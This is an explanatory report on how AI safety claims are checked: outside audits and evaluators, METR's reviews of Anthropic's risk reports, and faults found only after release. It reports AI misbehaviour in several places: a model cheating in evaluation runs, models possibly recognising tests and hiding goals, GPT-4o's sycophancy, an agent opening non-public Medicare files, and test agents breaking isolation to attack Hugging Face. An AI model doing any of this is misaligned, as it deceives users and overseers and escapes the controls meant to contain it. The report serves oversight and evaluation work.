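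OpenAI's training guidelines come closest to a complete rule. Under them, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time. Nobody can delay the pause by putting off a decision, because it doesn't require one. OpenAI has not announced a similar rule for released models, where a pause would cut off paying customers.

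## Third-party assessment compared with the developer's own case

A developer may be biased towards its own safety case, so a sceptical reader will want an outsider to examine it. However, an independent adviser did little to make the Nimrod aircraft safer. The value of an outside assessment depends on how free the assessor is to look for faults and report them.

### Who selects, pays and publishes

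An assessor can be a third party by ISO's definition and still depend heavily on the supplier. Suppose the developer of the chat assistant hires an evaluator to check its claim about biological agents. The evaluator designs its own tests and reaches its own verdict, so it would probably count as a third party. The contract might nevertheless contain these terms:

- The developer selects the evaluator, and can select a different one next year.
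- The developer pays, and its fees make up half of the evaluator's income.
- The developer sets the scope, which covers direct requests but not attempts to split the task into harmless-looking questions.
- The developer controls access, and offers two weeks with the finished model but no training records.
- The developer must approve the report before anyone publishes it.

An honest and competent evaluator who signed this contract could miss the most likely way to bypass the safeguards, or find it but be unable to tell anyone.

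The right to block publication is most harmful when a developer can commission several assessments. Suppose each evaluator catches a false claim 80% of the time and never faults a true one. A developer making a false claim then has a 20% chance of a favourable report from one evaluator. If it hires three evaluators whose mistakes are independent, and suppresses any unfavourable report, it has a 49% chance of having at least one favourable report to publish. A buyer who was initially 80% confident in the claim could justifiably be 95% confident after a favourable report from a single evaluator, but only 89% confident if the developer might have hidden reports from two others.

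### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The clearest evidence that such terms matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the most polluting ones have had to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons each year and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Private auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose certification for a false report.

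The rules didn't work. According to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements alone would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them. The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories. They left about half under the old rules, chosen at random, and changed four things for the rest:

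- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. At 45,000 rupees (about $900), it was nearly twice what other factories paid on average and enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

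Towards the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories still under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot in chimney gas), but the engineers found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly one reading in 20.

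Factories also polluted less once their auditors were more honest. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

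### Checking the checkers

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, and reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as it began. That is some evidence of the bonus's separate effect, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that after engineers had recently rechecked one of an auditor's clients, that auditor reported more accurately at factories under the old rules.

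The experiment rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest firms, because some firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. A firm's good reputation is therefore weak evidence that it will report truthfully on a client that can replace it.

The four changes probably depended on each other. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone occasionally repeats a reading.

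A government institute could recheck AI evaluators in a similar way by rerunning a random fifth of their tests. If an evaluator falsified ten results, there would be an 89% chance that the institute would rerun at least one of them. The developer would have to keep a frozen copy of the system for these reruns. Rechecking also suits measurements, such as readings from a chimney, better than judgments, because two reviewers may honestly disagree about whether a safety argument is convincing.

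Randomly assigning AI evaluators would be harder, since few organisations can evaluate advanced models and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such fields. They also warn that their results may not apply elsewhere and that the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period. Nobody appears to have tried random assignment or random rechecks with AI evaluators.

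### What AI evaluators usually get to see

Until recently, outside evaluators often received the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives three reasons why this is not enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do harm inside the company long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that final testing could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

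Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do more of this work itself. Still, a test at release cannot undo something a model did on the developer's own network two months earlier.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that even good tests may reveal little about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary for more reasons when evaluators test several agents working together than when they test one model. NPR also described a lopsided relationship between evaluators and AI companies, with no uniform rules to protect the weaker side.

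Some evaluators now also examine the developer's reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced models, did this in its October 2025 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, after Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, nothing it had left out at the companies' request was important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from such a statement whether they are missing something important, while the developer reveals almost nothing confidential.

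### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Two METR reviews of Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.6 let readers compare a developer's case directly with an outsider's view of it. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that the model might act against people's interests on its own initiative, for example by hiding a weakness in code. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that the model might automate research and speed up the development of something dangerous.

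| | Sabotage | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conclusion | The risk of catastrophe is very low but not negligible | The risk of catastrophe is very low |
| What METR saw | The unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | A private supplement with an internal review, some monitoring results and details of a staff survey |
| METR's verdict | It agreed with the conclusion but found several supporting claims weak | It agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence inadequate |
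| What changed | Anthropic revised the report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones | METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, and dropped one significant objection and one minor one |

Anthropic's argument about sabotage relied on four general claims. METR accepted three but was uncertain about the fourth, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, because the model might recognise the test scenarios as artificial. METR also had its own evidence from measuring how long a task each model could complete. It had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and the earlier Opus 4.5 in five, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

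Both of Anthropic's reports relied on a survey in which 16 employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none believed it could. But five had initially given more worrying answers, including two who thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five for clarification and then counted all their answers as negative.

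METR objected that following up only with people who had given worrying answers could bias the result. It saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had received only summaries of the conversations. In its March review, METR wrote that all five employees had changed their answers, but when it reviewed the same evidence again, it found that one of them had never directly answered the question.

Another weakness of the survey was that its most reassuring answer was a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

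METR's agreement with Anthropic depended partly on what happened after release. It said it was more confident in its conclusion about sabotage because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. On automated research, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone. It came to agree because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of science.

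The record of customer use is better evidence about whether a model can automate research than about whether it will commit sabotage. If a model could automate a whole field, some customers would probably notice and say so, but a model that was good at hiding its goals could produce a clean record for weeks.

METR improved Anthropic's arguments but did not change either conclusion. It could not have stopped the release of Opus 4.6, which was already public. By the time the second review came out in May, METR had to warn readers that the review did not apply to Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

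The terms of both reviews let Anthropic veto publication. It never did, and the only redaction changed the wording of one minor point in the first review. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so readers would have noticed if one had not appeared, which removes much of the advantage of a veto. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

Neither review shows what would happen if METR concluded that a risk was high, when Anthropic would have far more to lose from publication. Outside review also remained optional for Anthropic's next major report, in August 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request such a review but had not used it.

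### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. They would have access similar to an employee's, so they could watch training, talk to staff and see how Anthropic builds and releases its models. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees,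 but it could still lose a valuable partner if its report were damaging.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. SecureBio was also working as an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. It had also discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. This would remove the most obvious financial pressure but limit the work to what donors will fund.

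OpenAI's programme began with a dispute over the dismissal of three employees in October. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That would matter whoever is right about the dismissals, because an evaluator with an employee's access still depends on other employees to explain what the documents leave out.

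On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements did not give them the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI may well have met that weaker standard.

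Two weeks after the accord's signing, nobody had settled how such evaluators should be funded or to whom they should report. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, proposed in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute them and publish the result. Apollo warned that the scheme might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored their findings when making decisions. It would at least make developers commit to a claim before the evaluation starts, so they couldn't quietly replace it with an easier one afterwards.

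### Levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could describe two weeks of testing or years of access to a company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, published it in January 2026 when he launched his nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

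A Level 1 audit lasts for a limited time and examines particular systems. It includes some outside testing but gives auditors only limited access, much like the evaluations companies already commission, according to Fortune (2026). Confidence in the findings rises with each level. At Level 4, auditors would check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tried to deceive them.

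An auditor who asks for a list of every dangerous-capability test a developer has run may, at Level 1, have to trust that the list is complete. At Level 4, the auditor would need a way to discover a missing test, perhaps by comparing the list with independent records of computer activity. METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 went deeper than ordinary testing but still relied largely on what Anthropic chose to share.

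The levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how much confidence can be placed in an audit's findings, so a Level 4 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company is dangerous. The paper recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also recommends that audits cover the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, none of which a test of the public product covers.

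### Reviews of whether companies keep their promises

An outsider can also check whether a company has followed its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) covers who should do the review, what information reviewers should see, how they should judge compliance, what they should publish, when they should do the work and how the company should respond. For each question it describes minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive options, so a company could start small and move to more thorough reviews later.

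A third-party review of whether a developer followed its own safety framework would not show that the framework is good enough, and it would be hard to carry out if the framework is vague. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, even a reviewer with full access to OpenAI's records would have had to choose between two readings of the company's framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The frameworks contained many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it difficult to prove a breach.

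The frameworks also provided little independent oversight. The median score for governance, which includes audit, was 20%, although a company that copied each competitor's best practice would have scored 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving even internal auditors. The scores measure written promises, so a company may do more or less than its document says. They date from 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its framework.

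### Certifying the company's management system

A company may also advertise that an accredited body has certified its AI management system, meaning its policies and procedures for managing AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for these systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, helps with part of the oversight of certifiers by setting requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these systems, such as the competence of their auditors.

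The certificate covers the company's procedures, not any particular model. A factory can record faults carefully and still produce a charger with a dangerous design. Similarly, an AI developer might require a senior manager to review every test failure before release. If the manager reviews a serious failure and accepts the risk, the company has followed its rule without making the model safer. The certificate can also stay in force while the company replaces its model several times.

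The standards have a further limitation for large general-purpose models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 mainly addresses AI built for narrow tasks and was developed largely before general-purpose models became prominent. A certificate is still useful evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for keeping records and following up problems. An inspector who later finds a fault will need those records.

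### Secrecy, delay and scarce expertise

Developers object that outside reviewers could leak their secrets. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive. Developers can address much of this concern by giving a reviewer the full document and publishing a redacted version. METR judged that publishing the five passages cut from Anthropic's sabotage report would have had downsides for the company without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could safely have released some information from one of them.

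Secrecy is a stronger objection to embedded evaluators, who see far more than one document and could leak anything an employee could. Developers can reasonably require evaluators to pass background checks and use secure computers. They should also give staff written rules on what they may discuss with evaluators, since the dispute at OpenAI suggests that unclear rules can silence people who have done nothing wrong.

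Another objection is that third-party assessment delays releases. METR's sabotage review took about four weeks from the first draft it received to publication, and its review of automated research took nine. If a month's delay costs a developer €50 million, as in the earlier example, waiting nine weeks for every release would cost more than €100 million. But METR shared its main objections within two weeks in the first review and three in the second. An embedded evaluator could also start during training and finish much of the work before the model is ready. A developer that still couldn't wait might first release the model to a small group of registered users.

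The shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer. METR is now assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. Better pay can attract more evaluators. In Gujarat, once the fee covered the cost of a proper audit, auditors offered to do more work than the researchers had for them. But learning to test an advanced model for deception takes longer than learning to measure smoke, so higher pay would increase the supply of AI evaluators more slowly.

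Scarcity could also give evaluators some bargaining power, because a developer can't easily replace a good one with someone more lenient. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may keep auditors more honest in a market with few firms, but say recent American experience with such markets suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator.

### What each kind of evidence costs

A developer's safety case and an outsider's tests fail in different ways, so it makes sense to pay for both where the possible harm is severe. An outside review of the safety case is cheaper than a full set of new tests and can show where testing would be most useful. METR had doubts about the staff survey, for example, so a useful test would measure what the model can do instead of asking 16 employees what they expect.

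| | Author | Evidence | Typical failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The supplier | A file of test results that outsiders may have no right to see | It is false and nobody checks | Low, once the supplier has done its tests |
| Safety case | The developer | Its own tests, design records and reasoning | The developer overlooks or omits evidence against its conclusion | Specialist staff time throughout development |
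| Outside review of a safety case | An independent reviewer | The developer's case, private documents and answers to questions | The reviewer never learns what the developer left out, or reports after release | A small team for several weeks, the developer's time and some risk of leaks |
| Independent testing | An independent tester | The tester's own results from the model | The tests are too few or too unlike real use, or the model recognises them | High, because testers need scarce skills and must repeat the work for new versions |

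## Which risks appear only after release

A developer can write an honest safety case, pass a competent outside assessment, and still learn of a serious fault from its customers. Some faults appear only after a great many people have used a system, or after they have used it for a long time. Others could have been found before release, but nobody ran the right test. More testing before release would help with the overlooked faults but do little about the rest, so it matters how common each kind is.

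### How tests before release miss a risk

Some risks appear only after release simply because they are rare. A developer who checks a sample of conversations before release will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. If customers hold 100 million conversations a day, that failure will happen about ten times a day.

Real users also do things that testers don't. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues point out that real health questions often differ dramatically from those in academic test sets, and that people change how they ask as they get used to a model. A test set that resembled real use in January may no longer resemble it in June, even if the developer hasn't changed the model. Physical conditions vary too. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the self-driving taxi company Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane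 but not stop. Floods are rare enough that a company's cars can drive a very long way without the company learning much about how they handle them.

Slow effects are even harder to detect before release, because a larger sample doesn't make up for a shorter test. If relying on an assistant for a year makes doctors worse at diagnosis, a two-week trial won't reveal it, even with a million doctors.

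Developers also can't test every combination of a model with other software. An agent with access to 20 tools can use them in 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, even ignoring order. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because what a model can do depends on the prompt, the tools and any system others build around it.

People who misuse a model on purpose study its defences and try again, which no one does to a charger's insulation. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who get ten tries can still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. A tester who made one attempt per attack could therefore truthfully report 7%, while an attacker who made ten would succeed about half the time. Attackers also share what works, so safeguards that a developer tested in March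 may face a better attack in April.

The system changes after the test. The developer releases an update, a customer connects a new database, or a website that the model reads changes its layout. Models may also behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

### Base rates from drugs and medical devices

Medicine offers the best figures on how often risks appear only after release, because regulators examine new drugs before sale and record what they learn later. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. According to Medical Xpress (2017), 32% of them later had at least one safety event, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind), 59 safety announcements and three withdrawals.

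These drugs had passed far stricter tests than any AI model has to pass. But most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist's account of the study. A trial of 1,000 patients has about a 10% chance of including at least one case of a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000, and a trial that follows patients for six months cannot detect a harm that takes two years to develop.

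The FDA approves some cancer drugs early, on preliminary evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 such drugs approved from 2011 to 2020 (69%) later had a safety action. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 32% that Downing and colleagues found, because it includes ordinary new warnings, which they left out. By their narrower definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) would count. The comparison therefore gives no good reason to think that serious risks emerged more often after early approval.

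Withdrawing a harmful drug can take years longer than discovering the harm. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* covers drugs that companies or regulators withdrew. For those launched after 1960, the first report of an adverse reaction came a median of four years after launch, and the first withdrawal a median of ten.

AI-enabled medical devices have a shorter record.

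| Products | Later action | Time to action |
|---|---|---|
| 222 new drugs, approved 2001–2010 | 32% had a safety event | Median of 4.2 years to the first |
| 52 cancer drugs approved early, 2011–2020 | 69% had a safety action, broadly defined | Median of 2.2 years to the first |
| 950 AI devices, recalls checked in November 2024 | 6.3% recalled | 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance |
| 903 AI devices, followed to August 2024 | 4.8% recalled | Median of 458 days |

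The figures for the 950 devices come from Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Nearly all of these devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, under which a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but need not run a forward-looking trial on patients. More than half of the recalls concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and other factors.

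Lee and colleagues note that the share of AI device recalls that came within the first year was about double the share for all 510(k) devices. Many AI devices are too new to have had recalls in their fifth or sixth year, which inflates the early share and weakens it as evidence of early failure. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 5.8% of AI devices had been recalled, a lower rate than for other 510(k) devices.

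*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the later figures, which cover 903 devices. Companies recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank considerably and became uncertain after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the devices. Companies also recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems, such as staff not operating the software as its maker expected. A laboratory test of the software alone would probably miss such problems.

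A low recall rate can also mean that few people are looking for problems. The main criticism in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* is that so few cleared devices have been tested this way. If nobody measures whether patients do better or worse, a device can harm them without being recalled.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the patient-record software that many American hospitals use. One feature, the Epic Sepsis Model, scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. The usual measure of such a score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

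In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan tested a model that hundreds of hospitals were already using. They found an AUC of 0.63 across about 38,000 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

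Epic's figures for its sepsis model may well have been accurate for the hospitals where it measured them. Across several outside studies, the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The mistake was to assume that results from a few hospitals would hold at others, because hospitals differ in their patients, in how they record data and in how they define sepsis.

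Nobody on a ward could easily have noticed that the model performed badly. A nurse who sees one patient develop sepsis without an alert would need hundreds of cases to tell a bad model from an unlucky miss, because even a good model misses some patients. Finding the problem took a research team with access to complete records, and the results were published 20 months after the last patient in the study went home.

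Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In a study of 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, a clear improvement. But results still varied widely between institutions, and staff still faced many false alerts. The study advises every hospital to test the model locally.

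### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon complained that the assistant flattered them absurdly. It praised bad business ideas and congratulated people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

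OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that by Sunday 27 April the company had concluded from users' feedback and its own monitoring that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in full use for about four days.

The update had passed OpenAI's tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the favourable results. The sycophancy came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of flattery, so both the training and the user trial favoured sycophantic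 responses.

This fault was overlooked but simple to test for. An evaluator could have given the model 200 terrible plans and counted how often it praised them. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add such tests and treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

State law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove round the front of it and down its other side while children were getting off. America's car safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only this incident, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought it highly likely that there had been others.

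The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to look through footage from cameras on its buses. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the footage showed 20 illegal passes since the first week of classes in August. The district's bus drivers had not reported any of them.

Waymo's monitoring had also picked up an incident on 22 September. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the problem to software it released on 20 August. Its cars already had a feature to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The new software changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and sometimes caused a car that had stopped for a school bus to classify itself as being in the way and drive on. Waymo decided on a correction on 30 October and had installed it in all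 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, 56 days after the first incident it knew of. It counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

On 5 November Waymo wrote to the Austin district that updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district replied, in a letter NHTSA published, that it had counted five more violations since then. Some of these may have involved cars without the correction, which Waymo was still installing. Later violations are harder to explain that way. According to School Transportation News, Waymo tested its cars with seven of the district's buses, yet the cars kept passing buses. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the district's count had reached 23 by late January 2026.

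Waymo had probably found a real cause, but not the only one. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before Waymo released the software it blamed. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes another cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly and asked a remote employee whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The employee, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. The human drivers of five other vehicles also broke the rule by passing the same bus.

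NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after it. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

### Two incidents with OpenAI's agents

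In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. OpenAI found out in August, one to three months later, and the public learned of it in September. Because opening a file doesn't damage anything or interrupt anyone's treatment, there may be no victim to complain, so someone has to read the records of what the agent did.

From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, the company did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The test depended on the agents being isolated from one another and confined to their task. In its own investigation, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and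 files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

### What better testing would have caught

Somebody outside the original tests exposed most of these faults, but that doesn't mean that only use could have exposed them.

| Case | What could have exposed it earlier | What only real use could show |
|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model | A silent trial on each hospital's own patients | How staff respond after months of false alerts |
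| GPT-4o update | A test for flattery, or more weight on the testers' doubts | How people fare after months of flattery |
| Waymo and school buses | Staged encounters with stopped buses after every software change | How often remote staff misread a scene on an ordinary working day |
| Medicare files | Forbidden files planted in a test network | Which real websites leave private files within an agent's reach |
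| Hugging Face breach | Attempts to break the isolation before the test began | Nothing, since it happened before release |

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the software on real patients without showing anyone its output, then compares that output with what happened. Such a trial would have revealed most of the Epic model's weakness without putting patients at risk. Testing could also have found Waymo's main fault, since school buses are common and the law on passing them is clear. But Waymo's engineers would have had to think of testing what a car does after it stops, and the feature that caused the trouble had seemed harmless until another part of the software changed.

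These cases suggest that different tests could often have found the faults that "appeared only after release" earlier. The right test is easier to design in hindsight, though, and a developer that ran every test that might later seem obvious would never release anything. The faults that need public use to reveal them are those that are very rare, emerge slowly, or depend on an adversary who hasn't yet tried to exploit them.

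### How much harm happens before a correction

When a fault does reach the public, the damage depends on how quickly the developer finds and corrects it. Let r be the chance that one use causes harm, and u the number of uses a day. The fault then causes r × u harms a day on average. It goes on doing so for D days until somebody detects it and for another C days until the developer has corrected it, so

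harm before correction = r × u × (D + C)

If a fault causes harm once in a million uses and customers use the system 100 million times a day, it would cause 100 harms a day. If detection and correction take four days, about the time OpenAI took with GPT-4o, the fault would cause 400 harms. If they take 60 days, close to Waymo's 56, it would cause 6,000. To offset the longer delay, the developer would have to make the fault 15 times rarer, and showing this would take a sample 15 times larger.

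Waymo took 38 days from the first known incident to decide to correct the fault, then 18 more to install the correction. It could have stopped the harm sooner by keeping its cars off the road during school runs. Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, recounts in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the Austin school district asked for this and Waymo refused. He asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating once it has proof that its software breaks the rules of the road. A company that sets such criteria in advance can stop the harm within hours, though it will lose some business.

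The formula holds only if the correction removes the whole fault. If it removes only half, the harm continues at half the rate until somebody notices the remaining fault.

### Where the formula fails

The formula's answer is correct but nearly useless for a single irreversible catastrophe. Suppose one use in ten billion leads to a disaster that kills a million people. At 100 million uses a day, the expected number of disasters is 0.04 in four days and 0.6 in 60 days. The chance of at least one disaster in 60 days is about 45%, and if no lesser incident gives a warning, the first sign of the fault is the disaster itself. A quick correction could then prevent a repetition but not the first million deaths. Surveillance helps with such risks only if near misses come first and somebody recognises them.

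The formula fails differently for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall downloaded copies. Suppose the developer publishes a corrected version and users move 80% of their activity to it. In the example above, the old copies would still cause 20 harms a day, or 7,300 over a year, compared with 6,000 from a hosted model that took 60 days to correct.

The formula also counts only uses after release. The agents in the Hugging Face breach were still being tested and had no public users, so u was zero and so was the predicted harm. One could count their test runs as uses, but surveillance of released products wouldn't cover them. Preventing that kind of harm requires someone to monitor training and testing and have the power to stop them.

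### Harms that nobody reports

The number of days to detection, D, often depends on how many people report a problem. Suppose a developer starts to investigate after k reports, and a share s of all harms leads to a report. With r × u harms a day, it receives s × r × u reports a day, so

D = k / (s × r × u)

Multiplying by r × u gives the number of harms before detection:

harms before detection = k / s

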